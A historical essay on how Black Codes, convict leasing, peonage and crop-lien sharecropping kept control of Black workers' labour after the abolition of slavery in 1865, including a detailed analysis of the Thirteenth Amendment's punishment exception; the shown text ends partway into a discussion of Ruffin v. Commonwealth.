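# Black Codes, convict leasing and peonage as substitutes for slave ownership after abolition

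## What abolition removed and what employers still wanted

After the United States abolished slavery in 1865, officials and employers in the South used Black Codes, convict leasing and peonage to keep control of Black workers' labour. The Black Codes were laws that the former slave states passed in 1865 and 1866 to restrict the work, movement and rights of the roughly four million people whom abolition freed. Under convict leasing, states and counties hired out prisoners to private employers, who paid the government and controlled the prisoners. Peonage was forced labour to work off a debt. These practices lasted in some form into the 1940s. None of them gave employers legal ownership of workers, so judging how much of slavery they restored requires knowing what powers owners had held.

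### The powers of ownership

Owning a slave gave the master several separate powers, and legislators in the slave states wrote many of them into law. Under Louisiana's Civil Code of 1825, a master could "correct and chastise" a slave, provided he did not maim him or put his life in danger. Everything a slave possessed belonged to the master, and a slave could make no contract except one about his own emancipation. Under Article 183, which the website Mormonr reproduces, an enslaved mother's children belonged to her master whether or not she was married. An 1804 statute from the Louisiana territory, reprinted in the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *A Law Respecting Slaves*, let anyone seize a slave found away from home without a pass and take him before a justice of the peace, who could order a whipping.

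The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery and involuntary servitude, except as punishment after a criminal conviction. Congress passed it on 31 January 1865, and the states completed its ratification on 6 December, according to the National Archives' *13th Amendment to the U.S. Constitution*.

| Power | What an owner could do | After December 1865 |
|---|---|---|
| Compel work | Set the kind and hours of work, with no right of refusal | Ended, except for people convicted of a crime |
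| Keep the product | Take whatever the slave made or earned | Ended as a right; the division now depended on a contract |
| Sell or hire out | Sell, lend or mortgage the slave | Sale ended; governments could still hire out convicts |
| Recapture | Have a runaway seized and returned | Ended as a right of property; police could still arrest for a crime |
| Punish | Whip without trial | Ended for private owners; courts could still sentence |
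| Hold the children | Own every child of an enslaved mother | Ended |

The Thirteenth Amendment took the power to compel labor and punish workers away from private owners but left it with governments, which could use it against anyone convicted of a crime. A government could then pass the benefit on to an employer. The amendment also did nothing about land, wages or credit, so a freed woman who refused to work for her former owner might have nowhere else to get food.

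The usual legal yardstick for what came afterwards dates from sixty years later. The League of Nations' Slavery Convention of 1926 defined slavery as the "status or condition" of a person over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". The legal scholar Jean Allain, in *Slavery Convention*, follows the definition from there into a 1956 United Nations convention and the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court. Its drafters never listed the powers they meant. In 1953 the Secretary-General of the United Nations supplied a list, on the assumption that they had been thinking of a Roman master's authority over his slave:

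- someone can buy the person;
- the master can use the person's capacity to work without any limit except those in law;
- the master keeps the product without paying what the labour is worth;
- the master can transfer ownership to someone else;
- the person cannot end the status by his own will;
- the status passes to his descendants.

This list omits recapture and whipping, which were how owners in the American South kept people from leaving. It also carries less authority than the definition itself, because the Secretary-General was inferring what the drafters had in mind.

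Allain (2007), in *The Definition of 'Slavery' in General International Law*, argued that the drafters of the definition had separated the powers of ownership from ownership. On his reading, a person can be a slave in fact even if no court would uphold anyone's title to him, so the end of legal title in December 1865 does not settle whether slavery ended everywhere in the United States. The Research Network on the Legal Parameters of Slavery, which included Allain, tried to make this usable in court in *The Bellagio–Harvard Guidelines on the Legal Parameters of Slavery* (2012). It treated possession as central to slavery. Possession here means control over a person like the control one has over a thing, which takes away his liberty for a period whose end he cannot foresee. Under the guidelines, neither an employer's ordinary management of workers nor forced labour without possession is slavery.

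Debt slavery is hard to classify. In 1936 a committee of League experts, which Allain quotes, observed that it is temporary in theory, since it ends on repayment, but that debtors often lived in conditions that made repayment impossible. The committee still declined to call this slavery unless the master also exercised an owner's powers. By that test, a farm worker who earned next to nothing but could move every January was exploited but not a slave, while one whom a sheriff would bring back if he left was much closer to being a slave. The test leaves an awkward gap in the American case, though, because when the United States joined the convention in 1929, its reservation, which vLex's *Slavery Convention* reproduces, opposed forced labour "except as punishment for crime".

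### Planters and freed people in 1865

Planters came out of the Civil War with land and little else. Confederate money was worthless, and they no longer owned the people they had bought, mortgaged and counted as wealth. For a time even their hold on the land was uncertain, because freed families had settled on farms that white owners had fled. The settlers had help from the Freedmen's Bureau, the federal agency that oversaw the change from slavery to paid labour between 1865 and 1872. President Andrew Johnson removed them and gave the land back, as Schlager Group's *Sharecropper Contract* recounts.

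After abolition, planters lacked a workforce that would stay. Cotton needed workers to plant in spring, weed through the summer and, above all, pick in autumn. A field hand who left in September for a better offer could cause his employer to lose part of the year's crop. Enslaved field hands had not been free to accept such offers. Planters wanted workers who would remain from January to December and wait for their pay until the cotton was sold.

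Most freed people had no land, savings or tools, and they needed food for the months before a crop came in. The Freedmen's Bureau gave them no land and instructed them to sign written contracts with planters, often their former owners, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. The Republicans who governed in Washington believed a contract made labour free because both sides agreed to it. But people without land sometimes had little choice about signing, as Oxford University Press' *A Sharecropping Contract (1886)* points out.

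### The annual contract, the share and the lien

An annual labour contract bound a worker to one employer until the end of the year, with much of the pay due only after harvest. Lowcountry Africana's *South Carolina Freedmen’s Labor Contracts* reports about 8,000 contracts in the state in 1865 and 1866, covering nearly 130,000 freed people. Those who worked for wages generally earned $8 to $12 a month and had to buy their own food.

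An early contract from Autauga County, dated 1 June 1865, is transcribed in the Freedmen and Southern Society Project's *Contract between an Alabama Planter and Alabama Freedpeople*. W. C. Penick, a planter and former physician, signed it with eight workers, each of whom made an X. The workers would get no cash wage. They would receive a quarter of the wheat, sweet potatoes and syrup, along with the corn and fodder from a tract of about 65 to 70 acres. Penick would also provide medical care, but they would pay for the medicines. They had to work ten hours a day and be "willing to be controlled" by him in making the crop. Men were to repair fences, women were to spin and weave, and two men were to tend the stock on Sundays. Because the plantation did not have enough food, the workers also had to earn provisions wherever Penick sent them. Anyone who had worked the crop since January and now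 refused to sign would lose all share in it.

Of the powers in the table, Penick had regained control of his workers' time, on and off his farm, for about seven months. He could not sell them or keep everything they produced, and the arrangement had an end date. A purely formal comparison with slavery would miss these real differences, as well as how little bargaining preceded the signatures.

Sharecropping grew out of contracts like this. A sharecropper signed an annual contract to work a particular plot for a share of the crop. The share varied, and its value depended on who paid for supplies. In December 1865 a Tennessee planter, Thomas J. Ross, promised half the cotton, corn and wheat after expenses, but his workers had to provide their own food, clothing and medicine (Facing History & Ourselves, *Sharecropping Contract*). An October 1867 contract in the Library of Congress' *William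 A. Gladstone Afro-American Military Collection* set the share at one third.

Accounts differ on why sharecropping spread. Allen (2018), in a University of Georgia thesis, blames the Freedmen's Bureau for setting no meaningful standard contract and often leaving its local agents without the power to block abusive ones. Allen says planters were well on the way to sharecropping by 1866. Schlager Group presents sharecropping as a compromise that freed people accepted because the alternative was gang labor, as under slavery. Both accounts can be true, since a family might well have preferred farming its own plot to working in a gang, even if it had only those two options because it owned no land.

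The crop lien added debt. A landlord or merchant advanced food, seed and clothing in the spring in exchange for a lien, a legal claim on the coming harvest until the cropper repaid the debt, and collected first when the crop came in. Suppose a crop sold for $240 and the cropper's half was $120. If he owed the store $135, he ended the year owing $15 and needed new credit to start the next one. The creditor usually kept the books, and many croppers could not read them. General O. O. Howard, who headed the Freedmen's Bureau, had recommended giving workers a lien on the crop until the planter paid their wages, but he did not require it.

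### How the substitutes fed one another

Asbury Penick, one of the contract's eight signers, left the plantation in mid-September 1865. A Freedmen's Bureau officer gave him written permission to change employers. A week later a justice of the peace in Wetumpka refused to honour the permission, found him guilty of vagrancy and sentenced him to thirty days' labour on the town's streets. No private employer benefited from this labour, and one case can't establish how common such prosecutions were. But a local court was already treating a worker who broke his contract as a criminal before the Thirteenth Amendment was ratified and before the state had written its new code.

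Southern lawmakers and courts had, or soon acquired, several legal tools for forcing people to work. Vagrancy laws made it a crime to be without work, a home or visible means of support. Enticement laws punished employers for hiring workers under contract to someone else. False-pretences laws treated leaving a job after taking an advance as evidence of fraud. The Thirteenth Amendment's punishment exception, which allowed involuntary servitude for people convicted of crimes, gave officials a constitutional argument for forcing prisoners to work. A criminal surety was an employer who paid a convicted person's fine and costs in return for a labour contract.

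A worker caught by one of these measures could end up subject to the next. A man who reached January without a contract risked a vagrancy charge. The court fined him and added its costs, which he could not pay. The county might then hire him out or lease him to a mine or railway. Otherwise a surety paid for him, and he signed a contract to work off the sum, with his food and clothing added to the debt. If he ran away, he risked a second conviction, with a new fine and a longer contract. If he looked for a better employer, anyone who hired him away risked penalties under the enticement law. Many people went through only one or two of these steps, and the laws differed by state and changed over time.

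The main dates run from abolition to the Second World War:

- 1865: Congress passes the Thirteenth Amendment in January and the states complete ratification in December.
- 1865–1866: Southern legislatures pass the Black Codes.
- 1867: Congress outlaws peonage throughout the United States.
- 1868: Georgia's military governor leases 100 prisoners for railway work.
- 1894: Tennessee stops leasing convicts, after free coal miners had attacked the prison stockades and released prisoners.
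- 1904–1906: Federal prosecutors pursue employers for peonage in Alabama and Florida.
- 1908: Georgia ends convict leasing.
- 1911: The Supreme Court strikes down Alabama's false-pretences law in *Bailey v. Alabama*.
- 1923: Florida ends leasing by its counties, after a whipping boss flogged a young white prisoner, Martin Tabert, to death.
- 1928: Alabama becomes the last state to end convict leasing.
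- December 1941: Attorney General Francis Biddle orders federal prosecutors to pursue involuntary servitude more actively.

The last date mainly marks a change in federal policy, and the practice continued after it. In 1954 two brothers in Sumter County, Alabama, received federal prison sentences for holding two Black men in peonage.

### The surviving evidence

Each kind of evidence historians have for this history has its own gap. Statutes survive well but don't record how often sheriffs enforced them. Constitutional records preserve what members of Congress argued in public, which may differ from what the ratifying states understood. Labour contracts survive in the thousands, but the digital collection *Freedmen's Bureau Labor Contracts* has only 6,102 from five states, fewer than planters and workers signed in South Carolina alone. The Virginia Open Data Portal's *Freedman's Contracts*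 also warns that employers could largely ignore the terms. Prison accounts and death registers were kept by the officials and lessees who had most reason to distort the figures. Testimony describes treatment that no ledger would list, but only from people whom investigators reached and who dared to speak. Graves can prove deaths, and bones sometimes show signs of hard labour, but the dead can seldom be identified. Court cases give the most detail, but only about the few people who managed to bring one, and the outcome can still be missing. Asbury Penick, for example, appealed to the Freedmen's Bureau, and nobody has found the reply. Statistical studies cover whole states over decades, but they require separating the effect of a law from everything else that changed in the same places and years.

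## What the Black Codes required

Asbury Penick's thirty days on the streets of Wetumpka came from an ordinary vagrancy charge, which an Alabama court could hear without any new law. Southern legislators soon wrote laws that applied explicitly to freed people. Mississippi's legislature passed the first set between 22 November and 1 December 1865. South Carolina, Alabama and Louisiana followed before the year ended, six more states by the end of June 1866, and Arkansas in 1867, as Warlick (2020) recounts in *What's Past is Prologue*, a thesis on North Carolina's code. President Johnson had asked the former Confederate states to renounce slavery, secession and their war debts, but otherwise left them largely to govern themselves.

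### Mississippi's rules for work

Mississippi's main act, "An Act to Confer Civil Rights on Freedmen", allowed freed people to sue, own personal property, marry one another, testify in cases that involved them, and bring criminal charges against white people. But it barred them from renting or leasing land outside an incorporated town. Bartels reprints most of the text in *Black Code of Mississippi (25 November 1865)*. Warlick reads the act as a ban on owning land too, but it contained no rule either way on buying a farm. This made little difference to most families, who had no money to buy land and, if they could not rent it either, had to grow cotton on a landowner's terms.

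Every black person in the state also had to have a "lawful home or employment" on 8 January 1866, the second Monday of the month, and again each January. They needed written evidence of it, either a labour contract or a licence to do "irregular and job work". The mayor issued these licences or, in the country, a member of the county's board of police did, and the official could revoke them for cause. The deadline came about six weeks after the act passed, just as planters were looking for workers for the new season.

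Contracts for more than a month had to be in writing, and a local official or two disinterested white people had to read them aloud to the worker. The act treated each as an "entire" contract, so a worker who quit early "without good cause" forfeited the wages he had earned that year. At ten dollars a month, a worker who left on 1 October could lose as much as ninety dollars.

A worker who quit without good cause also risked arrest. Civil officers had to seize him and return him to his employer, and anyone else was allowed to do the same. The captor earned five dollars plus ten cents for each mile between the place of arrest and the place of delivery. The employer paid this fee and deducted it from the worker's wages, so a man caught thirty miles away owed eight dollars. An employer could also swear an affidavit and get a warrant that was valid in any county.

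This is close to the owner's old power of recapture, and the 1804 Louisiana statute had likewise let anyone seize a slave who had no pass. Unlike a slave, though, the Mississippi worker had the right, at least on paper, to leave for good cause. He could ask a justice of the peace to decide whether he was under contract and whether he had a good reason for leaving. If either side appealed to the county court, he could be sent back to the same employer while he waited.

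Under the enticement section of Mississippi's code, anyone who persuaded a worker to leave his employer, knowingly hired one who had left, or knowingly gave or sold him food or clothing faced a fine of $25 to $200. Offenders who did not pay could be jailed for up to two months, or up to six if they meant to employ the worker outside Mississippi.

### From no contract to hired out

The state's amended vagrancy act set out what would happen to a man of twenty-five living in the countryside who had no contract, licence or work on 8 January 1866.

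1. Sheriffs, constables and marshals had to report him. An officer who neglected this duty risked a fine of up to $100.
2. A justice of the peace, mayor or alderman tried him immediately. Any black person over eighteen with "no lawful employment or business" was a vagrant.
3. The sentence was a fine of up to $50 and, if the court chose, up to ten days in jail.
4. He had five days to pay. He had the same five days to appeal, but for that he needed to post a bond of $25 to $150.
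5. If he did not pay, the sheriff had to hire him out to whoever would cover the fine and costs in return for "the shortest period of service".

The sheriff in effect auctioned the man's labour, and the bidder who offered the shortest term won. Suppose the fine was $50 and the costs were $10. A planter who valued the man's labour at $10 a month might offer to take him for six months, and a neighbour who offered five months would win. If only one planter turned up, the man might serve a year for the same $60, because the act set no maximum term and no minimum value for a day's work. It also didn't prohibit neighbours from agreeing not to bid against each other. If nobody would take him, the county could treat him as a pauper.

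The sheriff had to give preference to "the employer, if there be one", who could pay the fine and deduct it from the worker's wages. This let employers keep workers who were convicted while already employed, for instance for "unlawfully assembling", which the act also counted as vagrancy. It did not help a planter who wanted a man with no contract. The vagrancy act gave no preference to former owners, but a companion act did when courts bound poor black children to masters as apprentices.

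Counties also had to levy a tax of up to one dollar a year on every black person between eighteen and sixty, to support black paupers. Failure to pay was *prima facie* evidence of vagrancy, meaning it counted as proof unless the accused could rebut it. The sheriff was to arrest the defaulter and, without the five-day wait, "proceed at once" to hire him out to anyone who would pay the tax and costs.

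A separate penal act fined black people $10 to $100 for preaching without a licence from an organised church, making "insulting gestures" or committing other minor offences. Teaching American History's *Black Codes of Mississippi* includes the section that required the sheriff to hire out those who could not pay to "any white person" who would take them for the shortest time. The vagrancy act had allowed hiring out to "any person". That act also covered white offenders, including men who usually associated with freed people "on terms of equality", and set higher maximum penalties for them of $200 and six months in jail, but its rule on hiring out applied only to black defendants.

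Some online copies of these laws have errors. The Center for History and New Media's *Mississippi Black Code* gives the maximum fine for a black vagrant as "150" and dates the January deadline to 1966. Bartels and Teaching American History both give the fine as fifty dollars.

No section gave anyone title to a worker, but several gave employers things that title used to secure. The text is therefore closer to ending slavery in law while keeping a form of it in fact. Bartels describes the reverse, with lawmakers accepting that slavery had ended in fact but keeping a form of it in law.

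### South Carolina's masters and licences

South Carolina's legislators passed their code between 19 and 21 December 1865. According to the extracts in the Lowcountry Digital History Initiative's *South Carolina's 'Black Code'*, the law called Black people who contracted to work "servants" and their employers "masters". Farm servants worked from sunrise to sunset and needed permission to leave the premises or receive visitors. A servant who left without good cause lost the wages due to him. Masters could no longer whip adult servants themselves, but they could complain to a judge or magistrate, who could order a whipping or a fine and then send the servant back to work.

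Some clauses protected servants. Masters could not normally demand work at night or in bad weather, and a servant could complain to a judge that his task was too heavy. The judge could reduce or increase it.

The licensing rules closed off work other than farming and contract service. A black person needed a licence from the district judge for any other trade, even as someone else's employee. A licence cost $100 a year for a shopkeeper or pedlar and $10 for an artisan. The state's labour contracts commonly paid eight to twelve dollars a month, so a shopkeeper's licence cost about eight months' to a year's pay. Applicants had to satisfy the judge of their skill and good moral character, and the judge could revoke a licence for abuse. Trading without one brought a fine of double the fee, half of which went to the informer.

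South Carolina's definition of vagrancy covered "all persons" without a fixed home and respectable employment and did not mention race, but the penalties differed by race. Warlick reports that a black offender who could not pay a fine owed a day of forced labour for each dollar, while a white offender spent a day in jail. He also found that black workers had three months to sue over a broken verbal contract, while white claimants had four years.

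### Louisiana and North Carolina

Louisiana's legislators approved an act on 21 December 1865 that let adults bind themselves to five years' service on farms or plantations, in factories or as domestic servants. The text in Sage American History's *Louisiana & Mississippi Black Codes* contains no reference to race. The act also covered people who came of age in other states or abroad, so the legislators may have had immigrant labour in mind too. It set no punishment for leaving an employer before the five years ended.

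North Carolina's code of March 1866 is the usual example of a mild one. The historian J. G. de Roulhac Hamilton praised its "justice and moderation" in 1914. Unlike Mississippi's code, it did not bar freed people from renting farmland. Nine states rewrote their vagrancy laws in 1865 and 1866, and only North Carolina did not provide for hiring out vagrants.

Warlick disputes the reputation of North Carolina's code. His best evidence is a contract rule, reprinted in ANCHOR, an online history of the state. Any contract worth ten dollars or more that involved a black person was void unless the parties put it in writing and a literate white person witnessed it. The rule appeared to protect people who could not read, but farm hands usually worked before they were paid, so an employer could take their labour and then claim the contract was void. The code also kept an older law that barred black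 residents from returning if they left the state for ninety days.

The vagrancy law was race-neutral and applied to anyone able to work who had no apparent means of support and did not seek honest employment. The accused could avoid trial by paying the costs and posting a bond for a year's good behaviour. Otherwise the court could fine him, imprison him or send him to a workhouse for as long as it thought fit. A vagrant who could not pay the fine could choose to work it off under an indenture instead of going to prison. Warlick argues that white officials would use this discretion mainly against freed people, who were least able to post a bond. This inference is reasonable, but the law's wording alone cannot prove it.

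Historians also disagree about what the lawmakers wanted. Eric Foner has emphasised their desire for a stable plantation workforce, while William Cohen has emphasised their desire to restrict movement. Warlick thinks neither aim fully explains the code in North Carolina, which grew about an eighth as much cotton as Mississippi in 1860 and had fewer large plantations. He concludes that its legislators wanted control in general. Yet the state had 331,059 enslaved people in 1860, and the new code included an enticement law to hold workers to their contracts, so labour can hardly have been a minor concern.

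### The Freedmen's Bureau's own contracts

The federal government opposed much of this legislation but also pressed freed people to sign labor contracts. During the war, the Union army in Louisiana put freed people to work for ten dollars a month under one-year contracts that they could not break. The Freedmen's Bureau continued to use annual contracts, and its agents sometimes helped local authorities round up "vagrants" and place them with employers.

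Warlick describes the contract forms that Bureau agents used in North Carolina for the 1866 season. Workers promised at least ten hours a day, faithful labour and "respectful" behaviour. Employers promised kind treatment, quarters and rations. Most of the pay came at the end of the year, and a worker who broke the contract forfeited the balance. Some later printed forms limited the forfeit to half the year's pay or required clear proof of the breach.

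The forfeiture clause worked much like Mississippi's. But the Bureau's forms did not authorise anyone to arrest a worker and carry him back, and its officers sometimes took the worker's side, as one did for Penick. General John Robinson, who ran the Bureau in North Carolina, complained in November 1866 that some farmers dismissed their hands on frivolous pretexts as the crop ripened, to avoid giving them their share. He advised freed people to insist on monthly cash wages, but many still preferred a share.

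### How the army and Congress stopped the Codes

The *Chicago Tribune* wrote that Northerners would turn Mississippi into "a frog-pond" before they allowed such laws. Mississippi legislators passed most of the state's code in November 1865, and General Howard declared most of it invalid that same month. General Daniel Sickles, the army's commander in South Carolina, set aside that state's code within weeks. On 12 January 1866 General Ulysses Grant ordered commanders across the South to protect black people from prosecution for acts that the courts did not punish equally when white people committed them.

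Virginia's new vagrancy act did not mention race, but General Alfred Terry forbade officials to apply it to black people. He thought employers were combining to hold down wages and that the act would force freed people to accept low pay, which would be "slavery in all but its name". Terry judged the law by its likely effect, which few later courts would do.

Freed people also objected, and a Colored People's Convention in Charleston petitioned Congress to make "the laborer as free to sell his labor as the merchant his goods".

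Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in April 1866 over President Johnson's veto. It made freed people citizens and gave them the same right as white citizens to make and enforce contracts, sue, testify, and buy or lease land. It also required the same punishments for both groups and made it a misdemeanour for officials to deny these rights. The Reconstruction Acts of 1867 then put most of the former Confederacy under military rule.

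The Civil Rights Act required that the law treat Black and white citizens equally. Mississippi's January deadline did not meet this requirement because it applied to "every freedman, free negro and mulatto", but a vagrancy law for "all persons" could. The explicitly racial sections of a code were therefore much more vulnerable to the act than the neutral ones, which may explain why accounts of North Carolina conflict. According to ANCHOR, the act invalidated the state's code, while Warlick maintains that the legislature never repealed it and that it lasted through the century.

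### What the texts leave out

The statutes don't show how often they were enforced. Mississippi's deadline fell on 8 January 1866, after Howard had rejected most of the code and four days before Grant's order, so the state had little time to enforce it without federal interference. Its courts could fine a black vagrant at most fifty dollars, and the usual fine may have been lower. Some historians have suggested that North Carolina never enforced its code.

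Towns made their own rules in addition to state laws. Opelousas, Louisiana, required freed people to have written permission to enter and barred them from living there except under a white resident's supervision. Local ordinances like this drew less attention from Washington than state laws did.

A full set of court dockets would show how many people the courts convicted, but it would miss those who gave in for fear of arrest, such as a woman who signed a poor contract in December because she feared arrest in January. Finding out how many people did this takes other evidence, such as letters, testimony or changes in wages.

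### The same devices in race-neutral words

The main devices of the Black Codes came back in laws that applied to everyone. North Carolina's 1866 enticement law carried only financial penalties, but in 1867 the legislature made enticement a crime. In a later case, workers left one employer for another, and Justice Reade of the state supreme court objected in dissent to enforcing their original contract, which let the employer drive them off in November and keep everything they had earned. He called this "a condition worse than slavery". North Carolina also passed a false-pretences law. Between 1893 and 1909 every Southern state passed a new vagrancy law, generally harsher and vaguer than those of 1865.

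Emigrant-agent laws applied to recruiters who hired workers for employers in other states. They served the same purpose as the longer jail term in Mississippi's enticement section, but states usually wrote them as taxes. Georgia charged each agent $500 for every county in which he did business, more than four years' wages for a worker earning ten dollars a month. One agent challenged the tax as an interference with workers' freedom to move and with interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court upheld it in *Williams v. Fears* (1900). The Court accepted that personal liberty included freedom of movement, but held that the tax fell on the agent's business and affected workers only incidentally. A worker could still leave Georgia if he found the job and the train fare himself. Measuring how much such laws reduced movement and wages requires statistical evidence.

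Vagrancy laws long outlasted the Black Codes. In *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972) the Supreme Court considered a Florida ordinance against "rogues and vagabonds", "common night walkers" and "common railers and brawlers", all of whom also appear in Mississippi's act of 1865. Both lists descend from English vagrancy laws, so the resemblance does not show that Jacksonville copied a Black Code. Police had arrested four of the defendants, two white women and two black men, while they were driving together. The officers denied that race played any part in the arrests. The Court struck the ordinance down because it did not make clear what it prohibited and left the police free to arrest almost anyone. The ruling was not based on race or forced labour.

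## The punishment exception in the constitutional record

In addition to a fine, a vagrancy conviction brought a freed worker under the Thirteenth Amendment's punishment exception: "except as a punishment for crime whereof the party shall have been duly convicted". Historians and lawyers still disagree about whether the drafters meant to allow how Southern officials used it. Since 2018, voters in eight states have removed similar exceptions from their state constitutions.

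### From the Northwest Ordinance to the Senate

When the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment, the wording of its punishment exception was 78 years old. In 1787 the Continental Congress passed the Northwest Ordinance to govern the territory north-west of the Ohio River, and Article 6 banned slavery and involuntary servitude there "otherwise than in the punishment of crimes". According to *B. Historical Analysis*, a legal essay on prison labour, lawmakers later used the Ordinance as a template for the Missouri Compromise and for limiting slavery in the District of Columbia. Thomas Jefferson had drafted an earlier version of the ban, which already contained the exception. He may have taken the idea from the Italian criminologist Cesare Beccaria, whom he admired and who wanted to replace the death penalty with lifelong enslavement for the worst criminals.

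John Henderson of Missouri proposed an abolition amendment in the Senate in January 1864. The next month Lyman Trumbull of Illinois presented a revised text that, as the Heritage Foundation recounts, closely followed the Northwest Ordinance of 1787. Charles Sumner of Massachusetts proposed a text that declared all persons equal before the law, so that nobody could hold another as a slave, and made no exception for crime. Other senators preferred the Ordinance's familiar language. Sumner withdrew his proposal, and the Senate passed Trumbull's version in April.

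The senators therefore chose a text with the exception over one without it, but they seem to have done so because the text came from the Ordinance. Few records of the committee's deliberations survive, and neither Congress nor the state legislatures discussed the exception much before ratification. Sumner, one of the few who did, argued that the punishment words in the Ordinance had been meant to let states go on imprisoning debtors and making them work.

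GPO (2017), the federal government's printing office, states in its annotated Constitution that Congress "reproduced the historic words" of the 1787 Ordinance, but the wording differs slightly. The Ordinance allowed servitude "in the punishment of crimes", while the amendment allows it "as a punishment for crime". Nobody seems to have explained the change at the time, but the later argument for a narrow exception depends heavily on the word "as".

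### Sales at the courthouse door

In December 1866, a year after the Thirteenth Amendment was ratified, the *Annapolis Gazette* in Maryland advertised the sale of "a Negro man named Richard Harris, for six months". The county circuit court had convicted Harris of larceny that October. The sale was to take place at the courthouse door at noon on Saturday 8 December, according to the notice, which Childs (2015) reprints in *Except as Punishment for a Crime*. *Slavery Under the Thirteenth Amendment* (2016), a law review article, quotes the notice's last lines, which stated that the court had sentenced Harris "to be sold as a slave" and that the terms were cash.

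Courts in the region had sentenced people to slavery long before the war. Gillman, Graber and Whittington reprint part of *Aldridge v. Commonwealth*, an 1824 case about John Aldridge, a free man of colour whom a Virginia court had convicted of grand larceny. Virginia law allowed courts to have free people of colour whipped and sold as slaves for this crime. Aldridge argued that the sentence violated the state's bill of rights, and the General Court rejected his appeal. When Congress allowed slavery as a punishment for crime, courts had already imposed it within living memory, mostly on free Black people.

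Republicans in Congress complained in 1866 and 1867 that courts were selling freed people into service as punishment. Pope (2019), in *Mass Incarceration, Convict Leasing, and the Thirteenth Amendment*, reports that the Republican majority had already outlawed the early, race-based forms of convict leasing within a few months of ratification. The Civil Rights Act required equal punishment, so a state that sold only Black thieves was breaking federal law by the time Harris was put up for sale. The Act also repeated the punishment exception in its first section, which suggests that Congress saw no need to change the exception's wording.

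A legislature could get around a rule of equal punishment by making convicts of every race liable to be leased. The House of Representatives then passed a bill against convict leasing, even under race-neutral laws. The Senate postponed it, and Republicans turned their attention to Black voting rights.

### Did the exception open the way to forced labour?

Many historians, film-makers and campaigners hold that the Thirteenth Amendment's punishment exception made convict leasing possible and that vagrancy laws supplied the convicts. Meyn (2024), in *White-on-Black Crime*, calls this the "conventional account". A book review on the history website Bunk describes a stronger version, which critics call "Thirteentherism". On that view, the amendment gave constitutional protection to a leasing system that was close to slavery and later grew into mass incarceration.

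The evidence for this view's claim about what the words meant is much better than the evidence for its claim about what they caused. The exception comes after both "slavery" and "involuntary servitude", and nothing in the sentence limits it to the second. Some states drafted more carefully. Louisiana's constitution prohibits both "except in the latter case as punishment for crime", so it allows involuntary servitude as a punishment but never slavery. California and North Carolina draw the same line. The Annapolis court evidently believed it could still sentence a man to be sold as a slave, although we cannot tell from a newspaper notice whether the judge had thought about the new amendment.

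Howe argues in *Slavery as Punishment* that the original public meaning of the exception authorises slavery as a punishment. He finds the results abhorrent and uses them to attack originalism, the theory that judges should apply the Constitution as the public understood it when it was adopted. A worse original meaning strengthens his case against originalism, so the same conclusion would be more convincing from someone without that incentive. Still, the exception's wording and pre-war practice both support his reading.

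The claim about causes is weaker. Asbury Penick, for one, was sentenced before ratification. In *Demystifying the 13th Amendment and Its Impact on Mass Incarceration*, an essay published by the African American Intellectual History Society, Patrick Rael contends that white supremacists had "much more powerful and overt legal devices" and would have done the same without the exception. McLennan, in *Untangling the Nineteenth-Century Roots of Mass Incarceration*, also doubts that today's prisons descend from the exception, since Northern states had run a vast system of forced prison labour before the Civil War.

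JSTOR Daily's *Race, Prison, and the Thirteenth Amendment* summarises research by the historian Daryl Michael Scott, according to which Black leaders after emancipation, among them Ida B. Wells and Mary Church Terrell, often compared convict leasing to slavery but did not specifically blame the amendment. They might be expected to have attacked the punishment exception if they thought it was the cause of leasing.

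The exception probably mattered most as a legal defence for the states. Without it, a leased prisoner could have argued that any forced labour was unconstitutional, and the state would have had no obvious answer, although a Southern court in the 1880s might still have rejected his argument.

### The argument for a narrow exception

Pope thinks the usual reading is the one former slaveholders wanted. In his account, they and their Democratic allies in Congress argued that a convicted person lost all protection, so a state could sell him into slavery for life or lease him for a term. Republicans rejected this and held that a convict remained protected against servitude imposed for any purpose other than punishment, such as raising money for the state, making a profit for a private business or controlling Black workers.

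Under this reading, Maryland could have made Richard Harris work in prison for larceny, because the work would have been part of his punishment, but it could not have auctioned him for cash. The buyer wanted six months of labour and the county wanted money, and neither aim had much to do with stealing. The same reasoning would rule out most convict leases.

The rule would be hard to apply. A state that leased prisoners to a railway could say the lease was both a punishment and a source of revenue, and a judge would have to decide which purpose counted. The House bill would have avoided the problem by banning the practice outright.

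The strongest evidence for Pope's argument is that the Republicans who had just written the amendment moved against leasing almost immediately. But supporters of the bill that passed the House may have believed that the amendment already banned leasing and wanted a statute to enforce it, or they may have feared that the amendment did not. The Senate postponed the bill, which leaves the question open. Timing is also a problem, because the states ratified the amendment in 1865, before most of these complaints. A congressman's speech in 1867 is good evidence of what he thought by then, but weaker evidence of what a legislator in Ohio or Georgia had agreed to.

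Evidence from state constitutions gives Pope some independent support. *For the Punishment of Crime* (Woodward-Burns, 2025) argues that punishment clauses served to separate free from enslaved labour and to make clear that convicts were not slaves. That purpose fits badly with a sentence "to be sold as a slave". It is weaker evidence against leasing, since the article also covers convict leasing in the Old Northwest, where the Ordinance had applied. Lash (2023), writing about abortion, maintains that the Ordinance's text defines the original meaning of the amendment. If so, how people in the Northwest treated convicts between 1787 and 1865 should count for more than the speeches of 1867 or a Maryland auction.

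For several decades, states leased prisoners without facing a serious challenge under the Thirteenth Amendment, and courts have taken the lack of challenges as a sign that leasing was lawful. Pope answers that Democratic paramilitaries had ended Reconstruction by force, after which nobody was in a position to enforce the Republican view. He is right that the lack of challenges is weak evidence, because leased prisoners were mostly poor, often far from any lawyer and under the control of the people they would have had to sue. But it also meant that no court tested the narrow reading when it would have mattered most. The exception's wording favours the broad reading, while Congress's conduct in 1866 and 1867 favours the narrow one.

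### The "slave of the State"

The best-known judicial statement on a convict's status came from a murder appeal, *Ruffin v. Commonwealth*, which the Supreme Court of Virginia decided on 11 November 1871. Virginia had hired out the prisoner, Woody Ruffin, to work on the Chesapeake and Ohio Railroad. An act of 1870 allowed the governor to hire out able-bodied convicts to "responsible persons" for work in quarries or on railways and canals. On 10 July 1870, in Bath County, Ruffin killed a guard named Louis Swats while trying to escape. The railway's contractors, not the state, had hired Swats to watch their convicts.

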